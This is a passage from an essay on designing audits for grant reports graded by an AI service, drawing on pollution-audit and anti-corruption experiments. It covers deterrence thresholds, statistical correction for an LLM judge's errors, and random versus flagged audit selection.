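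*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) shows how badly this worked. Auditors reported that 7% of factories were over the legal limit for soot and dust from boilers. Independent engineers who took the same readings soon afterwards found that 59% were. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. The average factory paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, less than it cost to take the readings properly, so some auditors probably hadn't taken them.

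For two years, the researchers and the state regulator changed the system for about half of 473 factories:

- They assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund.
- Engineers made unannounced visits to re-check a random 20% of the readings.
- In the second year, the auditors whose readings best matched the re-checks earned more.

Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report a reading as legal when it wasn't. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported higher pollution at the factories that hadn't hired them. Factories responded by cutting pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the dirtiest plants, which face the harshest penalties. But the share of readings within the limit hardly changed.

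The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so it can't show which mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests the bonuses helped. Duflo and colleagues also argue that the changes depend on each other. For example, an auditor that a factory can't dismiss might still take a bribe if nobody re-checks its work.

The company selling an AI grading service has an interest in next year's contract, even though the model does not. Suppose grantees could choose among ten approved services, and one of them passed 80% of reports while the others passed 60%. That service would win customers even if nobody offered a bribe or admitted why they had switched. A program office that wants good news about its own grants has a similar reason to pick a lenient model.

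So neither the grantee nor the office that runs the program should choose the model, write the rubric or pay for the grading. A separate evaluation office could do all three, using a central budget to pay a fee that doesn't depend on the grades. It should also decide whether to keep a grading service based on how well the service's grades match field audits. Deep Funding also rewards its models for accuracy, but it measures accuracy against a jury's opinions, while the Gujarat experiment measured it against a second set of readings.

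### How many audits are enough

A simple model gives a first estimate. Let $G$ be what a grantee gains by exaggerating if nobody audits it. An audit removes that gain and costs the grantee a further $F$, which could include a fine and the loss of future grants. If the chance of an audit is $a$, exaggeration stops paying when

$$aF > (1-a)G, \quad \text{or} \quad a > \frac{G}{G+F}$$

With a gain of $50,000 and a penalty of $200,000, the threshold is 50,000/250,000, or 20%. A funder with 300 such grants would need to audit slightly more than 60 of them.

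This assumes that an audit always uncovers the exaggeration. If it does so only with probability $d$, the funder has to divide the threshold by $d$:

| Gain | Penalty | Chance that an audit finds the exaggeration | Audit rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | $200,000 | 100% | 20% |
| $50,000 | $200,000 | 50% | 40% |
| $50,000 | $50,000 | 100% | 50% |
| $200,000 | $200,000 | 100% | 50% |
| $50,000 | $200,000 | 15% | Impossible (133%) |

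The last row may explain part of what happened in Indonesia, where auditors visited every village in the group but rarely found proof of theft. In that situation, the funder would do better to spend its money on making each audit more thorough than on doing more audits.

Real grantees won't all stop exaggerating at the same threshold, because their gains, penalties and consciences differ. Avis and colleagues cite a Brazilian experiment by Zamboni and Litschig in which the government told 120 municipalities that it would audit 30 of them a year later. The announcement raised their chance of an audit by about 20 percentage points, and the share of purchasing processes that involved waste or corruption fell by about 20%.

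The formula also makes it tempting to audit very few grants and set ruinous penalties. With a penalty of $5 million, the threshold falls to 1%, or three grants out of 300. *Clause for Concern*, by Garbuz, Procaccia and colleagues, finds a similar problem with rewards. In their model, a buyer gets a cheap first signal about someone's work and can pay for a more informative check. If the buyer can commit to checking at random, there may be no best contract, because the buyer can keep saving money by raising the reward and checking less often. Capping the reward for checked work solves the problem.

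Penalties are limited by what an organisation can pay, and a charity with $100,000 in the bank can't pay $5 million. Auditors also make mistakes, and a mistaken penalty of that size would destroy an honest organisation.

### Correcting the total

Audits of a random sample can also help estimate how many programs succeeded across the whole portfolio, even if the AI grader makes many mistakes. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends a correction for such mistakes that the statisticians Rogan and Gladen published in 1978.

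Let $t$ be the real success rate, $s$ the share of true successes that the AI passes, and $c$ the share of true failures that it fails. As *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) explains, the AI's pass rate $p$ is a mixture of correct passes and mistaken ones, which the funder can solve for $t$:

$$p = s\,t + (1-c)(1-t) \quad\Rightarrow\quad t = \frac{p + c - 1}{s + c - 1}$$

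Suppose the AI passes 70% of programs, and checks show that it passes 90% of true successes and fails 60% of true failures. The real success rate is then (0.70 + 0.60 − 1)/(0.90 + 0.60 − 1), or 60%. For 300 programs, the full picture looks like this:

| | AI passes | AI fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Really succeeded | 162 | 18 | 180 |
| Really failed | 48 | 72 | 120 |
| Total | 210 | 90 | 300 |

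Without the checks, the funder sees only the bottom row. It can use the correction to work out that 180 programs succeeded, not 210, which is enough for an annual report to parliament. But it can't tell which 48 of the 210 passes are wrong. Each program with a pass still has about a 77% chance of having succeeded (162/210), so the funder can't use the correction to decide which of them to pay.

In an ordinary spot check, a person grades the same report again, so a "true success" means only a report that a person would pass. Both the AI and the person would pass the manager's 100 invented jobs, and the corrected total would include them. To correct for false reports, the sample has to consist of field audits, and the auditors shouldn't see the AI's grade beforehand.

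### Small samples and old error rates

The correction needs a reasonable number of failed programs in the sample, because $c$ depends entirely on them. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used an AI judge to check whether items other models recommended were in a catalogue. For one dataset, people had identified only three items missing from the catalogue, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero.

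The job-training funder could get equally silly answers. If its audits found three failed programs and the AI had graded two of them as failures, the corrected success rate would be 65%. If the AI had caught only one, the rate would be 14%, and if it had caught none, 300%. Even with 40 failed programs in the audits, chance could easily move the estimate to 52% or 66%. These errors grow as the grader gets weaker, because the formula divides by $s + c - 1$, which gets closer to zero.

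*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) describes an alternative that avoids the division. The funder starts with the success rate among the audited programs and uses the AI only to adjust for a lucky or unlucky sample:

$$\text{estimate} = \text{audited success rate} + \lambda\,(\text{AI pass rate overall} - \text{AI pass rate in the sample})$$

Suppose 38 of 60 audited programs (63%) succeeded, and the AI had passed 75% of those 60 but only 70% of the whole portfolio. The sample was probably a little better than average. The funder chooses $\lambda$ to make the estimate as precise as possible. If $\lambda$ is 0.5, the estimate falls to about 61%.

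The Rogan–Gladen formula lets a funder reuse last year's error rates and skip this year's audits, but this works only if the AI still makes the same mistakes at the same rates. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied the formula to an AI's judgements of whether 65,704 pairs of items from reviews of scientific papers were similar. The researchers had measured the AI's error rates on 164 pairs, none of which came from two human reviewers. They say it is plausible but untested that the same rates apply to such pairs. A funder would take a similar risk if it measured the AI's error rates on large charities and applied them to village associations.

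The risk is greater when grantees learn to write reports that the AI will pass. Suppose the real success rate stays at 60%, but failing grantees get better at hiding their failures, so the AI now fails only 40% of them, down from 60%. Its pass rate rises from 70% to 78%. With last year's error rates, the corrected success rate would be (0.78 + 0.60 − 1)/0.50, or 76%, and the funder would report a false 16-point improvement. With new error rates, the formula gives 60% again. The funder therefore has to repeat the audits every round, and sooner if it changes the model or the rubric.

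### What audits cost small grantees

The audits in Indonesia cost about $335 each, or nearly 4% of the average project's cost. Olken estimates that each one reduced theft by about $468, so they were probably worth the money. Auditing between 4% and 100% of projects might have achieved most of the benefit for less. Auditing 20% would cost an average of $67 per project.

Much of an audit's cost doesn't shrink with the grant. A visit that takes two days at a large charity may take a day and a half at a small one, where the person answering the auditor's questions may also teach the course. The funder should therefore pay for the audit, including the grantee's time, and start with the cheapest check that could expose a serious lie.

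Ten phone calls might be enough to catch the manager who invented 100 jobs. About 30% of the 330 claimed jobs are false, so the chance that ten randomly chosen ones are all real is about 0.7¹⁰, or 3%. The caller should look up each employer's number independently, in case the manager invented that too. The calls take almost none of the grantee's time, and the funder can send an auditor if any of the ten jobs is false.

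The large penalty in the deterrence formula should apply only to claims that the grantee knew were false, and a missing receipt should lead to a request for it. Small organisations are more likely to have untidy records, and auditors in Indonesia found some fault in nine villages out of ten. If a grantee could lose its next grant over any fault, honest volunteers would stop applying.

Small grantees also can't pay large fines, so the formula seems to require more audits of the organisations least able to cope with them. Losing access to future grants is a better penalty for small grantees because it costs a dishonest one a lot even if it has no savings.

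### Choosing whom to audit

An AI grader could make audits more productive by flagging the reports most likely to be false, such as one that contradicts the grantee's earlier progress reports. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* tests a similar approach on work bought from AI providers. The buyer uses a quick, cheap check to decide when to pay for a detailed one, which reduced costs on question-answering and coding tasks. Charities differ from AI providers, but auditing them involves much the same trade-off between cheap and expensive checks.

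If the funder audited only the 60 most suspicious reports out of 300, though, grantees would learn to make their reports look ordinary. The auditors in Gujarat did this by inventing readings just under the limit, which were less likely to attract attention than reports of spotless factories. A grantee that knew what the AI flags could claim 62% instead of 66% and face no risk of an audit.

The solution is to give every grant a minimum chance of an audit and let the AI raise that chance for some. With the earlier figures, the minimum has to be about 20%. If the AI flags 60 of the 300 grants, the funder could audit a random half of those and a random fifth of the other 240, for 78 audits in total. The AI's flags add only 18 of these, since a flat 20% rate would already require 60. Grantees can know the rules without knowing which grants will be randomly selected.

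An estimate of the overall success rate has to account for programs' unequal chances of being audited. Suppose the funder audits 30 flagged programs and finds that 10 succeeded, then audits 48 others and finds that 32 succeeded. The raw success rate is 42/78, or 54%, which is too low because flagged programs are overrepresented in the sample. Each audited program in the flagged group represents two programs, and each of the others represents five. The estimate is therefore 10 × 2 + 32 × 5, or 180 successes out of 300 programs, which is 60%.

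The audits of unflagged grants also show whether the flags help identify failed programs. Here they did, since two-thirds of the flagged programs had failed, compared with one-third of the others. If the two rates had been equal, the funder should have gone back to choosing audits by lottery alone. It should also publish how often the AI flags small grantees and how many of those flags are justified, because a model that marks down plain writing could send auditors to the same village associations every year.

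Grantees should know from the start that an audit is possible, but the funder should hold the audit lottery only after the reports arrive, when nobody can adjust a report to the result. Brazil holds its audit draws in public, alongside the national lottery, so officials can't secretly spare anyone they favor. Its practice of exempting audited municipalities from the next several lotteries isn't worth copying, because their mayors know they won't be drawn during that time.
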